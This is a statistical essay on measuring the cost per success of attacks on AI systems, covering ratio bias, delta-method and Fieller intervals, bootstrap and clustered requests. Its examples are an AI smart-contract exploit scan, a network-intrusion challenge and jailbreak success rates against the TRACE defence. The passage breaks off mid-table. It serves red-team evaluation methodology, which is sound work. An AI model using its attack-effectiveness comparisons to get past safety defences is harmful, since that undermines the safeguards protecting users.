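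The bias is small compared with the uncertainty in a single scan, but it matters when someone combines many scans. Suppose 100 teams each ran a scan with two expected successes, and a reviewer averaged the costs from the teams that found something. The result would centre on $2,004, and adding more teams would not bring it closer to $1,738. The reviewer should instead divide the total spending of all the teams, including those that found nothing, by their total successes. With 200 expected successes, the bias is about 0.5%.

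### Why no formula removes the bias

If the number of attempts is fixed in advance, no formula for cost per success, including total cost divided by successes, is unbiased for every success probability.

Suppose there are n independent attempts, each costing $1 and succeeding with probability p, so that the long-run cost per success is 1/p. An estimator T is any rule that assigns a finite number to each possible sequence of successes and failures. A particular sequence with k successes has probability p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). The expectation of T is therefore

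E[T] = sum over all sequences of T(sequence) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

This is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. As p approaches zero, every term vanishes except the one for the sequence in which all attempts fail, so E[T] approaches the finite value of T for that sequence. But 1/p grows without limit, so E[T] cannot equal 1/p for every p.

With a single attempt, for example, an estimator equals a after a failure and b after a success. Its expectation is a + (b − a)p, a straight line that can cross the curve 1/p at no more than two points. With n attempts, E[T] can equal 1/p at no more than n + 1 values of p. This is why Wei and colleagues could find a constant that removes the bias at one success probability but not one that removes it at all of them.

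According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Unbiased estimator*, Andrey Kolmogorov proved that n attempts, each with success probability p, allow unbiased estimates only of polynomials in p of degree n or less. The share of successful attempts can therefore be an unbiased estimate of p, but 1/p has no unbiased estimate because it is not a polynomial.

The long-run cost per success also grows without limit as p approaches zero when costs vary between attempts. If a failed attempt costs c_F on average and a successful one c_S, the long-run cost per success is c_F/p + c_S − c_F. The proof still holds as long as neither cost distribution depends on p.

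A similar problem arises in estimating the logarithm of a probability. Van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, illustrate it with a gambler who loses the first 100 bets on a slot machine. The gambler can infer that the win rate is probably below 1%, but not whether it is 0.1%, 0.01% or zero. The difference hardly affects the expected winnings from the next bet, which are tiny in any case, but it greatly changes the cost per win. At $1 a bet, a win costs $1,000 on average if the rate is 0.1% and $10,000 if it is 0.01%.

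More attempts would reduce the bias, but the evaluator would need many more than 1/p, and p is unknown. Van Opheusden and colleagues considered choosing the number of attempts after roughly estimating p. That idea led them to a simpler rule, which is to continue until an attempt succeeds.

### Stopping after a preset number of successes

The proof requires a fixed number of attempts. An evaluator who instead continues until there have been r successes, as in the example of five successes on Irregular's challenge, gets an unbiased estimate of the cost per success, by Wald's identity. If that takes N attempts at $1 each, the estimate is N/r dollars. Lengyel's *Note on the Unbiased Estimation of a Function of the Parameter* shows that N/r also has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate under this stopping rule.

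The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had a different reason for proposing this kind of sampling in *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (1945). He pointed out that a fixed sample measures common things more precisely than necessary and rare things not precisely enough. In a count of 1,000 blood cells, the standard error for a type that makes up 20% of the total is 1.3 percentage points, or 6% of that share. For a type that makes up 1%, it is 0.31 points, or 31% of that share. To reduce the standard error to 10% of a rare type's share, someone has to count about 100 cells of that type, however rare it is.

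Stopping at a preset number of successes has the opposite effect on the success rate, making r/N a biased estimate. Haldane (1945) proved in *On a method of estimating frequencies* that (r − 1)/(N − 1) is unbiased. For five successes in 294 attempts, this gives 1.37% rather than 1.70%.

Girshick, Mosteller and Savage generalised the idea in 1946 to other stopping rules. Their method counts the orders of successes and failures that lead to the observed stopping point. The share of those orders that begin with a success is an unbiased estimate of the success probability. When the evaluator stops at the r-th success, the last attempt must be a success, and the other r − 1 can fall anywhere among the first N − 1 attempts. The first attempt is therefore a success in (r − 1)/(N − 1) of the orders, which is Haldane's formula.

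The relative standard error of N/r is √((1 − p)/r), or about 1/√r when successes are rare. The table below shows what this precision would cost if the smart-contract scan's true success rate were 2 in 2,849.

| Preset successes | Expected attempts | Expected cost | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,849 | $3,476 | 71% |
| 5 | 7,123 | $8,690 | 45% |
| 10 | 14,245 | $17,380 | 32% |
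| 25 | 35,613 | $43,450 | 20% |
| 100 | 142,450 | $173,800 | 10% |

These are only expected costs, and an evaluator who planned to stop at two successes would have a 5% chance of spending more than about $8,200. A spending limit would bring the bias back, because limiting the number of attempts makes the estimate's expectation a polynomial in p again. *Some Further Aspects of Sequential Estimation of 1/p* (Sinha and Bhattacharyya) attributes to Gupta (1967) the general result that any sampling plan that allows an unbiased estimate of 1/p must have no upper limit on the number of attempts.

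Xiao and colleagues would also have run out of contracts, because a hundred successes would take about 50 times as many as passed their filters. Dropping the requirement of $1,000 on exchanges would have raised the supply to 23,500, but the added contracts would have had less money in them, so the scan would have measured a different kind of target.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. If the researchers had planned to stop at two successes and the second had come on the last contract, $1,738 would have been an unbiased estimate, but its 95% interval would still have run from about $620 to $14,400. A practical compromise is to set both a target number of successes and a generous spending limit, and to report which one ended the evaluation. The bias is small if evaluations rarely reach the spending limit.

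### Profit per contract scanned

The net profit of $109 per exploit also has the number of successes in its denominator. At the average revenue of $1,847, one success would have meant a loss of $1,629 per exploit, and three would have meant a profit of $688. Dividing by the number of contracts scanned avoids this:

($3,694 − $3,476) / 2,849 ≈ $0.08

Each contract contributes its revenue minus its cost, and the number of contracts is fixed before the scan begins, so the profit per contract is a plain average with no ratio bias. It is also defined when no attack succeeds, in which case it would be a loss of $1.22 per contract.

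It is still very uncertain, because two contracts supplied all the revenue. The first exploit was worth about $2,500, which leaves about $1,194 for the second. When almost every contract yields nothing, the standard error of the total revenue is roughly the square root of the sum of the squared revenues, and

√(2,500² + 1,194²) / 2,849 ≈ $0.97

The standard error is about 13 times the estimated profit. Doubling it to get a 95% interval would be unreliable because the bell curve is a poor approximation with only two nonzero revenues. A rough alternative is to fix the revenue at $1,847 per exploit and use the Poisson interval for the number of exploits, which gives a range from a loss of $1.06 per contract to a gain of $3.46. Even if the true expected number of exploits were two, a repeat of the scan would have a 41% chance of finding fewer than two and losing money.

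That alternative understates the uncertainty, because exploits differ greatly in value. Among the 19 more recent SCONE-bench flaws that models exploited, two accounted for 92% of the total value. Suppose one contract in 20,000 had a flaw worth $100,000. Such flaws would add $5 to the expected profit per contract, but 87% of scans of this size would find none of them. The average profit would therefore be far too low in most scans, even though it would be unbiased over many scans.

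Profit also depends on when the attack happens. Xiao and colleagues estimate that the first flaw could have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when the most money was available. The profit would then have been about $5.87 per contract instead of $0.08, but the cost per flaw found would still have been $1,738.

Measuring profit requires a price for each success. Smart contracts provide one, but Xiao and colleagues note that valuing flaws in other software requires speculative assumptions about users, repair costs and later damage. A jailbreak usually has no market price either, so evaluators cannot simply replace cost per success with profit.

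## Microsoft's ratio metrics: the delta method step by step

Technology companies dealt with random denominators before AI evaluators did. A company testing a new web page might compare clicks per session, which is total clicks divided by total sessions, and both totals depend on which people happen to visit. *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics* (Deng, Knoblich and Lu, 2018) explains how Microsoft's platform for online experiments estimates the uncertainty of such ratios. Cost per success has the same form, with dollars in place of clicks and successes in place of sessions.

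The delta method works because a smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch. The reported cost per success is a curved function of two averages, the average cost of an attempt and the share of attempts that succeed. If both are close to their expected values, a straight line approximates the function well, and the standard error of a straight-line function is easy to calculate. Allowing for the curve's bend then gives the bias.

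### The expansion for cost and success

Suppose an evaluator makes n independent attempts. Let μ be the expected cost of an attempt, p its success probability and L = μ/p the long-run cost per success. The observed average cost is μ + a and the observed share of successes is p + b, where a and b are chance deviations that average zero. The reported cost per success, R, is therefore

R = (μ + a)/(p + b) = (μ + a)/p × 1/(1 + b/p)

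When x is small, 1/(1 + x) is close to 1 − x + x². Putting b/p in place of x, and dropping products of three deviations, gives

R ≈ L + (a − L b)/p + (L b² − a b)/p²

The straight-line part, (a − L b)/p, averages zero, so it adds scatter but no bias. Write σ_C² for the variance of an attempt's cost, σ_S² for the variance of its outcome, which is p(1 − p), and σ_CS for the covariance between them. Averaging over n attempts divides each of these by n, so

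variance of R ≈ (σ_C² − 2L σ_CS + L² σ_S²) / (n p²)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. *The Delta-Method and Influence Function in Medical Statistics* (Zepeda-Tello, Schomaker and colleagues, 2022) derives the same formula for a ratio of two means. A negative covariance makes the variance larger. For example, if successful attempts are cheap, an evaluation with unusually many successes also has a low total cost, and both lower the ratio.

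The remaining part, (L b² − a b)/p², does not average zero. Its expectation is the bias:

bias of R ≈ (L σ_S² − σ_CS) / (n p²)

The first term in the brackets comes from the random denominator and is always positive, by Jensen's inequality. The covariance term can have either sign.

All of this assumes that b/p is small. If every attempt fails, b/p is −1. At x = −1, the approximation 1 − x + x² equals 3, but 1/(1 + x) is infinite. The delta method therefore gives a finite bias and standard error even though an evaluation with no successes has no finite ratio.

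### The bias with about four successes

On Irregular's network challenge, 4.16% of runs succeeded, and the average cost was $40.18 for all runs and $7.15 for successful ones. If we assume 100 runs, the expected number of successes is 4.16.

The variance of the outcome is 0.0416 × 0.9584 = 0.0399. The covariance is the success probability times the difference between the average cost of a successful run and the average cost of any run, or 0.0416 × (7.15 − 40.18) = −1.374. The bias is then

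(966 × 0.0399 + 1.374) / (100 × 0.0416²) ≈ $222.5 + $7.9 ≈ $230

The random denominator accounts for nearly all of it. The price difference between successful and failed runs, large as it is, adds only $7.90.

Summing over the possible numbers of successes, as in the ten-attempt example, gives the exact bias. Among evaluations with at least one success, the average reported cost would be $1,272, or $306 above the long-run figure. The delta method misses a quarter of this bias because the share of successes typically differs from its expected value by 48%, which is too much for a short expansion to be accurate.

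The standard error also depends on how much the cost varies between runs. Irregular does not report this variation, but it has little effect. The standard error is $480 if all the failed runs cost the same and all the successful runs cost the same, and $489 if the standard deviation of a run's cost is as large as the average cost.

Ignoring the randomness in the denominator is a much more serious mistake. An evaluator might divide the standard error of the average cost, about $4.02 in the more variable case, by the success rate as if that rate were known exactly. This gives $97, about a fifth of the correct value. In *Ratios*, Franz (2007) calls this the zero-variance method and found it in several published psychology studies. In simulations, it produced intervals that were far too narrow whenever the denominator was relatively more variable than the numerator, as is usual when successes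 are rare.

### Rules of thumb for rare successes

Dividing the bias by L shows what matters most. With c_S for the average cost of a successful attempt, the covariance is p(c_S − μ), and

relative bias ≈ 1/(np) − c_S/(nμ)

The product np is the expected number of successes. In the network challenge, 1/(np) is 24.0% and c_S/(nμ) is 0.2%. The approximate bias cannot be negative, because successful attempts cannot account for more than the total expected cost.

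The relative variance also simplifies when successes are rare. Its term σ_S²/(np²) is then close to 1/(np) and usually much larger than the terms involving cost, so the relative standard error is about 1/√(np).

| Expected successes | Relative bias | Relative standard error | Bias as a share of the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 32% | 32% |
| 25 | 4% | 20% | 20% |
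| 100 | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 400 | 0.25% | 5% | 5% |

With 25 successes and a long-run cost of $100 per success, the bias is about $4 and the standard error about $20. The combined root-mean-square error is about $20.40, and removing the bias would only reduce it to $20. With 25 successes, it is therefore much more important to report an interval than to correct the bias.

With very few successes, the bias is larger, but the estimate of it is also less accurate, because the evaluator has to use the observed count in place of np. If all attempts cost the same and only one succeeds, the estimated bias equals the entire reported cost per success, so the corrected value is zero.

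### An exact formula for the bias

The bias also has an exact expression that needs no expansion. Let S̄ be the observed share of successes. By definition, the covariance of R and S̄ is the expectation of R × S̄ minus the product of their expectations. But R × S̄ is just the average cost of an attempt, whose expectation is μ. So the covariance is μ − p × E[R], and rearranging gives

E[R] − L = −Cov(R, S̄) / p

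The bias is positive when the reported ratio tends to be low in evaluations with many successes, as it nearly always is.

The formula requires a finite ratio in every evaluation. If the evaluator considers only evaluations with at least one success, every expectation in the formula must be conditional on at least one success, including the two that make up L. In the ten-attempt example, the average share of successes under this condition is 0.309, and $1 divided by 0.309 is $3.24. The average report is $4.17, and the covariance explains the $0.93 difference. Excluding the evaluations with no success lowered the starting point by $0.09, from $3.33 to $3.24, so the net bias is $0.83.

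A limit on the bias follows almost at once. A correlation always lies between −1 and 1, so a covariance can never exceed the product of the two standard errors. Therefore

|bias| / standard error of R ≤ standard error of S̄ / p

This is the Hartley–Ross bound. In the ten-attempt example, given at least one success, the bias is $0.93 and the bound is $1.09. For rare successes the right-hand side is about 1/√(np), which matches the last column of the table above. The bound is nearly exact there because the number of successes almost completely determines the ratio. An evaluator who expects 100 successes can leave the bias uncorrected, since it is at most about a tenth of a standard error.

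### Fieller's interval

The usual delta-method interval is the reported cost plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. E. C. Fieller's method, developed from 1932 onwards, tests every possible value of the long-run cost per success and keeps those that fit the data, without approximating the ratio.

For any candidate value v of the long-run cost per success, the average cost minus v times the share of successes has variance (σ_C² − 2v σ_CS + v² σ_S²)/n. Its expectation is zero if v is the true value. The 95% interval contains every v for which the observed difference is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. Squaring both sides of this condition gives a quadratic inequality in v, and Franz sets out its solutions. When both averages follow a bell curve exactly, and a t-distribution quantile replaces 1.96 to allow for estimated variances, the interval has exactly 95% coverage, meaning that it contains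 the true value in 95% of repeated evaluations.

von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, show how to draw the interval. Put the share of successes on the horizontal axis and the average cost on the vertical axis. A line from the origin through the observed point has a slope equal to the reported cost per success. Now draw an ellipse around the point to represent the uncertainty in both averages. The two lines from the origin that just touch the ellipse have slopes equal to Fieller's limits.

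If there are few successes, the ellipse lies close to the vertical axis, where the share of successes is zero, so the steeper line is nearly vertical and the upper limit is very large. If the ellipse crosses the axis, there is no upper limit. This happens when the share of successes is less than 1.96 standard errors above zero, which means three or fewer successes when attacks rarely succeed.

For the smart-contract scan with two successes, Fieller's method gives a cost of at least $728 per flaw, with no upper limit, once the evaluator discards the negative costs in the set. The exact Poisson interval for the same scan has an upper limit of about $14,400, because a single success proves that the success probability is above zero. Fieller's method can't use that fact because it relies on a bell-curve approximation.

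Franz cites a theorem by Gleser and Hwang (1987) showing that intervals with no upper limit are, in general, unavoidable for ratios. Any method that always gives finite limits for a ratio can have arbitrarily low true coverage, whatever its stated level. The delta-method interval has this problem because it is finite whenever at least one attack succeeds. The Poisson interval avoids this problem only because its upper limit becomes infinite when no attack succeeds.

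### A sign in the guide's algorithm

Deng and colleagues recommend the delta method over Fieller's because it is simpler and almost as accurate in large samples. Their Algorithm 1 also includes a bias correction, which uses the expression derived above but adds it to the point estimate. The expression is the amount by which the ratio is too high on average, so an evaluator should subtract it.

On the network challenge, subtracting the $230 gives $735, and adding it gives $1,196. Adding therefore roughly doubles the bias.

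But the added term appears to improve the intervals. Deng and colleagues simulated 10,000 data sets in each of several settings and counted how often each 95% interval contained the true ratio. With 20 observations in each group, the coverage was as follows.

| Type of data | Delta method | Delta method with the added term | Fieller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 94.2% | 94.2% | 95.6% |
| Poisson counts | 93.2% | 93.7% | 94.0% |
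| Yes/no outcomes | 94.0% | 94.9% | 95.4% |

If the simulations followed the algorithm as printed, a likely explanation is that the bias term moves the interval towards Fieller's. When the uncertainty is small, the midpoint of Fieller's interval lies above the reported ratio by about 3.84 (1.96²) times the estimated bias. Adding the bias once therefore moves the delta-method interval about a quarter of the way to that midpoint.

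The upward shift helps because when the delta-method interval misses the true cost, it is usually too low. If an evaluation has more successes than expected, the estimated cost is low, and the interval is short because the standard error is roughly proportional to the estimate. The true cost is then often above the upper limit. If an evaluation has fewer successes than expected, the estimated cost is high, but the interval is wide and usually still contains the true cost.

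The improvement is not consistent. With 50 yes/no observations, adding the term lowered coverage from 95.1% to 94.8%. With 200 observations, every method's coverage was within about a quarter of a percentage point of 95%, and with 2,000 it was closer still. An evaluator who wants a better interval should choose one that is asymmetric by design and leave the added term out of the point estimate.

These simulations also provide little evidence about rare successes. The yes/no denominator had a success probability of 0.5, so even the smallest sample had ten expected successes. An evaluation with 200 attempts and a 2% success rate has only four expected successes, so the reassuring results for 200 observations do not apply to it.

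### Denominators close to zero

Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2019), in *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations*, studied the harder case, where the denominator's mean is close to zero. In one set of simulations, the numerator had a mean of 1, the denominator's mean ranged from 0.75 down to 0.01, and both had a standard deviation of 1. When the denominator's mean was 0.01, the delta method needed more than 300,000 observations for its coverage to come close to 95%.

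Yes/no outcomes need fewer observations, because their standard deviation shrinks along with their mean. The relevant quantity is the mean of the denominator divided by its standard error. For a normal distribution with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 1, this ratio reaches 5.5 at 300,000 observations. For rare successes, the ratio is about the square root of the expected number of successes, so at a 1% success rate it reaches 5.5 with about 30 successes, or 3,000 attempts.

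Derumigny and colleagues propose a rule for the smallest sample at which the delta method is reliable. For success-or-failure data at the 95% level, the rule requires about 40 expected successes. They tried it on a French labour survey with 204,246 observations, estimating the share of women among people who earned more than a given wage. Only 44 people in the survey earned over €20,000 a month. Just above that wage, the sample fell below the rule's minimum, and at about that point the delta method and the bootstrap began to give different intervals. At very high wages, the lower limit of the delta-method interval was negative, which is impossible for a share.

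Franz's rule is more lenient. It accepts the delta method when the standard error of the denominator is less than a third of its mean, which for rare successes means more than about nine expected successes. The two rules differ because Derumigny and colleagues derive theirs from an inequality that holds for a very wide class of distributions, while Franz relies on simulations with normal distributions. For a fixed total cost and a Poisson number of successes, nine expected successes are enough for a rough interval, since the delta-method interval then has just under 93% coverage, compared with about 94% at 40.

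Neither rule helps when an evaluation may have no successes. Derumigny and colleagues leave the interval undefined when there are none, since calling it infinite would improve coverage without providing any information. Under that convention, no method can guarantee 95% coverage if the chance of no successes is above 5%, which happens when fewer than about three successes are expected.

### Log-scale, bootstrap and jackknife intervals

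Four successes in 96 runs would give a success rate of 4.17%, almost exactly that of the network challenge. If each failed run cost $41.61 and each successful run $7.15, the reported cost per success is $964. The 95% intervals below all come from these 96 runs.

| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Delta method | $1 | $1,927 |
| Jackknife | −$293 | $2,222 |
| Delta method on the log scale | $355 | $2,618 |
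| Exact Poisson, total cost fixed | $377 | $3,539 |
| Percentile bootstrap | $465 | $3,960 |
| Fieller | $474 | about $28,000 |

The delta method's lower limit of $1 is impossible, because the long-run cost per success cannot be less than the average cost of one attempt, about $40. Fieller's upper limit is possible but unstable, because four successes are barely enough for the method to give an upper limit. Using the t-distribution's 1.985 instead of 1.96 raises that limit to about $43,000.

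A simple improvement is to calculate the interval using logarithms. The logarithm of the ratio is the logarithm of the average cost minus the logarithm of the share of successes, and its standard error is approximately the relative standard error of R, here 0.51. The interval runs from the reported cost divided by e^(1.96 × 0.51), or 2.7, to the reported cost multiplied by 2.7, so it is asymmetric and cannot include a negative cost. Zepeda-Tello and colleagues use the same approach for the ratio of two probabilities.

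When the total cost is fixed and one to four successes are expected, the ordinary delta-method interval contains the true value in 83% to 91% of evaluations with at least one success, compared with 94% to 97% for the log-scale interval. The log-scale interval still fails when successes are extremely rare. If the expected number is 0.1, an evaluation with one success gives an estimate that is a tenth of the true cost per success. The log-scale interval extends only to 7.1 times the estimate, so it misses the true value. With no successes, the log-scale interval can't be computed.

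The bootstrap replaces formulas with resampling. The evaluator draws 96 runs at random, with replacement, from the original 96 and calculates the cost per success. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the percentile interval. Derumigny and colleagues found that the bootstrap often had better coverage than the delta method when the denominator was close to zero. Von Luxburg and Franz, however, reject bootstrapping a ratio directly because the resulting limits are always finite.

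For successes and failures, that objection depends on how the evaluator treats resamples with no successes. With k successes in the original data, the chance of such a resample is about e^(−k), which is 37% for one success, 5% for three and 1.8% for four. Software that drops these resamples without warning gives a misleading interval. If the original data have one success, every remaining resample contains it, so the upper limit is about the whole budget, which is also the reported cost. The exact Poisson upper limit is 39.5 times the budget.

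If the evaluator instead counts those resamples as infinitely expensive, the upper limit becomes infinite whenever they make up more than 2.5% of the total. That happens with three or fewer successes, the same cutoff as for Fieller's interval. In 1995, Hwang proposed another solution: bootstrap the standardised difference in Fieller's test, then solve the quadratic as before. This method can also give infinite limits, and it needs a rule for resamples in which no attempt succeeds and all attempts cost the same, because their standard error is zero.

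The jackknife leaves out one attempt at a time and recalculates the ratio. Suppose successes are rare and every attempt costs the same. Leaving out a failure hardly changes the ratio, but leaving out one of k successes multiplies it by about k/(k − 1). The average of the n recalculated ratios exceeds the full-sample ratio R by about R/(n(k − 1)). The jackknife multiplies this excess by n − 1 to estimate the bias as about R/(k − 1). The jackknife standard error of R is about R√k/(k − 1).

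For large k these agree with the delta method. With four successes, the estimated bias is 33% of the reported cost and the standard error 67%, compared with 25% and 50% from the rules of thumb. That is why the jackknife interval in the table extends below zero. With two successes, the corrected cost is about zero. With only one, the jackknife fails because one recalculation leaves out the only success and divides by zero.

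A more cautious method needs neither resampling nor an approximation for the ratio. The evaluator calculates separate 97.5% intervals for the numerator and the denominator, then divides the numerator's limits by the opposite limits of the denominator. Von Luxburg and Franz prove that the resulting interval has at least 95% coverage if the separate intervals are valid. With an exact Poisson interval for the four successes and an ordinary interval for the total cost, the range is about $330 to $4,560. This is wider than the log-scale interval, but it uses an exact interval for the success count, the part of the calculation most affected by small numbers.

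### Attempts on the same harmful request

All the formulas so far assume that attempts are independent. Repeated runs of one challenge fit that assumption, but a jailbreak evaluation usually makes several attempts on each of many harmful requests. Some requests are much easier to jailbreak the model with than others, so attempts on the same request tend to succeed or fail together.

Deng and colleagues have the same problem when they assign users at random to two versions of a website but count page views. They add up the numerator and denominator for each user and apply the delta method to those totals. In a simulation with 1,000 groups of different sizes, the true standard error was 0.00895. Treating every observation as independent gave an estimate of 0.00522, which is 42% too small, while the delta method on group totals gave 0.00908.

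For cost per success, the evaluator calculates each request's total cost and number of successes. In the variance formula, n becomes the number of requests, and the averages, variances and covariance are all computed from these per-request totals.

Suppose an evaluator makes ten $1 attempts on each of 100 requests. On 20 of the requests every attempt has a 50% chance of success, and on the other 80 the attack never works. The evaluator should expect 100 successes from $1,000, or $10 per success. Treating the 1,000 attempts as independent gives a relative standard error of 9.5%. But the number of successes per request has a mean of 1 and a variance of 4.5. The correct figure is therefore √(4.5/100), or 21%, about the same as for 22 independent successes.

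When every request has the same number of attempts and the same cost, this effect multiplies the variance by the standard factor 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of attempts per request and ICC, the intra-cluster correlation, is the share of total variance that comes from differences between requests. Here m is 10 and the ICC is 0.44, so the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.44, or about 5.

A bootstrap should likewise resample whole requests, with all their attempts, and a jackknife should leave out one request at a time. Resampling single attempts would treat attempts on easy and hard requests as interchangeable, and in this example the interval would be less than half as wide as it should be. Early stopping is another reason to keep requests whole, because it makes the number of attempts on a request depend on their outcomes.

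Resampling requests is correct if the evaluator wants to generalise to other requests of the same kind. If the evaluator cares only about these 100 requests, the differences between them are not a source of sampling error, and the evaluator should resample the attempts within each request. The relative standard error is then 7%, even lower than the 9.5% from treating all attempts as independent.

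## The TRACE defence: when cost and success are correlated

On Irregular's network challenge, the covariance between cost and success added only $7.90 to a bias of about $230. Covariance matters more when attacks succeed often and stop as soon as they succeed, which is common in jailbreak tests. *TRACE*, published in August 2026, reports several tests of this kind.

TRACE is also the name of the defence that the paper introduces. The researchers trained an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to assess the whole conversation before each reply and then to help, help cautiously or refuse. They ran seven attacks against the original model and the defended one, using the same 120 harmful requests each time, and calculated two figures for each attack:

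cost per successful jailbreak = average effort per request / ASR

Defense Robustness Index = cost per jailbreak with the defence / cost per jailbreak without it

An index of 5 means that a jailbreak takes five times as much effort as on the undefended model. The unit of effort (a conversation turn, an attempt or an iteration) depends on the attack, but it cancels in the index. The jailbreak counts below are the published ASRs converted back into numbers out of 120.

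| Attack | Cap per request | Stops at first success | Jailbreaks without defence | Jailbreaks with TRACE | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 3 conversations of 7 turns | No | 109 | 25 | 6.4 |
| Crescendo | 3 conversations of 10 turns | No | 89 | 17 | 5.2 |
| ActorAttack | 3 attempts | Yes | 54 | 5 | 11.9 |
| FITD | 3 attempts | Yes | 97 | 24 | 6.5 |
| Chain-of-Attacks | 10 iterations | Yes | 118 | 26 | 11.5 |
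| AMA | 9 iterations | Yes | 58 | 23 | 3.1 |
| ICON | 6 attempts | Yes | 104 | 2 | 121.9 |

The index multiplies two factors, the fall in ASR and the rise in average effort. For ICON, the ASR fell by a factor of 52 while average effort slightly more than doubled. For Crescendo, average effort hardly changed, so the index comes almost entirely from the fall in ASR. The fall in ASR is the larger factor for all seven attacks, partly because average effort cannot rise above the cap.

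### Stopping at the first success

With early stopping, a request that succeeds on the first attempt uses one attempt, while a request that never succeeds uses the full cap. Successful requests therefore cost less on average than failed ones, which makes the covariance between cost and success negative.

Suppose each attempt costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.5, and the attacker makes at most three attempts per request.

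| Outcome | Probability | Cost | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt succeeds | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Second attempt succeeds | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| Third attempt succeeds | 0.125 | 3 | 1 |
| All three fail | 0.125 | 3 | 0 |

The mean cost is 1.75 and the ASR is 0.875, so the long-run cost per success is 2. Successful requests cost 1.57 on average and failed ones cost 3. The average of cost times success is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.375, so

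covariance = 1.375 − 1.75 × 0.875 ≈ −0.156

The variance is 0.6875 for cost and 0.109 for success. In the delta-method formula, the terms for cost, covariance and success are 0.6875, 0.625 and 0.4375, which add up to 1.75. With 120 requests, the standard error of the cost per success is

√(1.75 / (120 × 0.875²)) ≈ 0.138

Leaving out the covariance gives 0.111, which is 20% too small. An evaluator makes this mistake by calculating separate standard errors for average effort and ASR, then combining them as if the two were independent. The correct calculation needs the cost and outcome of each request.

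There is a shortcut when every attempt costs the same and has the same success probability p. For each request, take the cost minus the number of successes divided by p. Each attempt adds 1 to this quantity if it fails and 1 − 1/p if it succeeds, which averages zero and has variance (1 − p)/p. The variances add up over the attempts, even though the attacker makes the later ones only after failures. In the example, 1.75 attempts at a variance of 1 each give the 1.75 above. The relative standard error then simplifies to

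√((1 − p) / expected number of successes)

With 105 expected successes in the example, this is 6.9%, or 0.138 on a cost of 2. The same formula applied when an evaluator stopped after a preset number of successes.

When the covariance is positive, leaving it out makes the standard error too large instead of too small. Suppose half of the requests succeed at a cost of 2.5, a quarter succeed at 1.5, an eighth succeed at 0.5, and an eighth fail at 0.5. The mean cost, the ASR and both variances are the same as before, but the covariance is +0.156. The three terms add up to 0.6875 − 0.625 + 0.4375 = 0.5, and without the covariance term the standard error would be 50% too large.

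The covariance could be positive if evaluators measured cost in tokens and the model refused briefly but complied at length. Figures in *TRACE* hint at this for STAIR, a rival defence that also reasons before it replies. Under attack, STAIR averaged 825 reasoning tokens on turns where it complied and 224 where it refused. The TRACE model averaged 403 on turns where it helped fully and 687 where it refused. These are averages per turn, and a failed attack usually runs for more turns, so the covariance over a whole request could still be negative for both defences.

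### Changing the attempt cap

With early stopping and a constant success probability, the long-run cost per success does not depend on the attempt cap. Let p be the success probability of every attempt on every request, and K the cap. The attacker makes attempt number j only if the first j − 1 attempts failed, which has probability (1 − p)^(j − 1). The expected number of attempts is therefore

1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(K − 1) = [1 − (1 − p)^K] / p

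The expression in square brackets is the chance of at least one success in K attempts, which is the ASR. Average effort is therefore ASR/p, and dividing it by the ASR gives 1/p for every K. The table shows the result for p = 0.1.

| Cap | Average attempts | ASR | Attempts per success | Relative standard error, 120 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 10.0% | 10 | 27% |
| 3 | 2.71 | 27.1% | 10 | 17% |
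| 6 | 4.69 | 46.9% | 10 | 13% |
| 10 | 6.51 | 65.1% | 10 | 11% |

A higher cap makes the estimate more precise because it produces more successes, but the quantity that it estimates stays the same.

The ASR is not stable in this way. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken comparing ASRs under different caps to comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. They sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak technique. With 50 tries per request, 83% succeeded at least once. Most of the dedicated jailbreaks in an earlier study of the same model scored below 60% with about 50 tries, although that study used a different judge of success.

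One test in *TRACE* shows how the two measures behave on real data. It uses a single-turn attack with up to ten independent attempts per request, and *TRACE* reports the ASR after three, five and ten attempts. *TRACE* gives the average number of attempts only for the cap of ten, where it is 8.0 with the defence. For the lower caps, the ASRs limit the average to a narrow range. With a cap of three, for example, the average is 3 minus the ASR after one attempt minus the ASR after two, and neither ASR can exceed 11.7%.

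| Cap | ASR with TRACE | Attempts per jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.7% | 23.7 to 25.7 |
| 5 | 21.7% | 20.5 to 22.0 |
| 10 | 38.3% | 20.9 |

With the defence, raising the cap from three attempts to ten more than triples the ASR but lowers the cost per jailbreak only slightly. The defence also looks more effective at the lower cap. Without it, the ASR is 67.5% after three attempts and 90.8% after ten, so the defence appears to cut the ASR by a factor of 5.8 at the cap of three but only 2.4 at the cap of ten. At the cap of ten, the defence raises the cost per jailbreak from 3.9 attempts to 20.9, a factor of 5.4.

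The proof assumes a constant success probability, but ICON's results on the undefended model do not fit that assumption. With a constant probability, an ASR of 86.7% under a cap of six attempts would imply 3.5 attempts per jailbreak. ICON needed 355 to 360 attempts per jailbreak with the defence, so an index of 121.9 implies only about 2.9 without the defence. Requests of unequal difficulty could explain the difference, and the cap would then affect the ratio.

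### Attacks that run every attempt

X-Teaming and Crescendo run three conversations for every request, even if the first one succeeds. The researchers count the cost of all three but at most one success per request. An attacker who wanted only one answer would stop at the first success, so this method overstates the attacker's cost, especially when the target is easy.

Suppose a conversation has a fixed cost of 1 and succeeds with probability 0.5 on the undefended model and 0.01 on the defended one.

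| Stopping rule | Cost per success, undefended | Cost per success, defended | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at first success | 2.00 | 100 | 50 |
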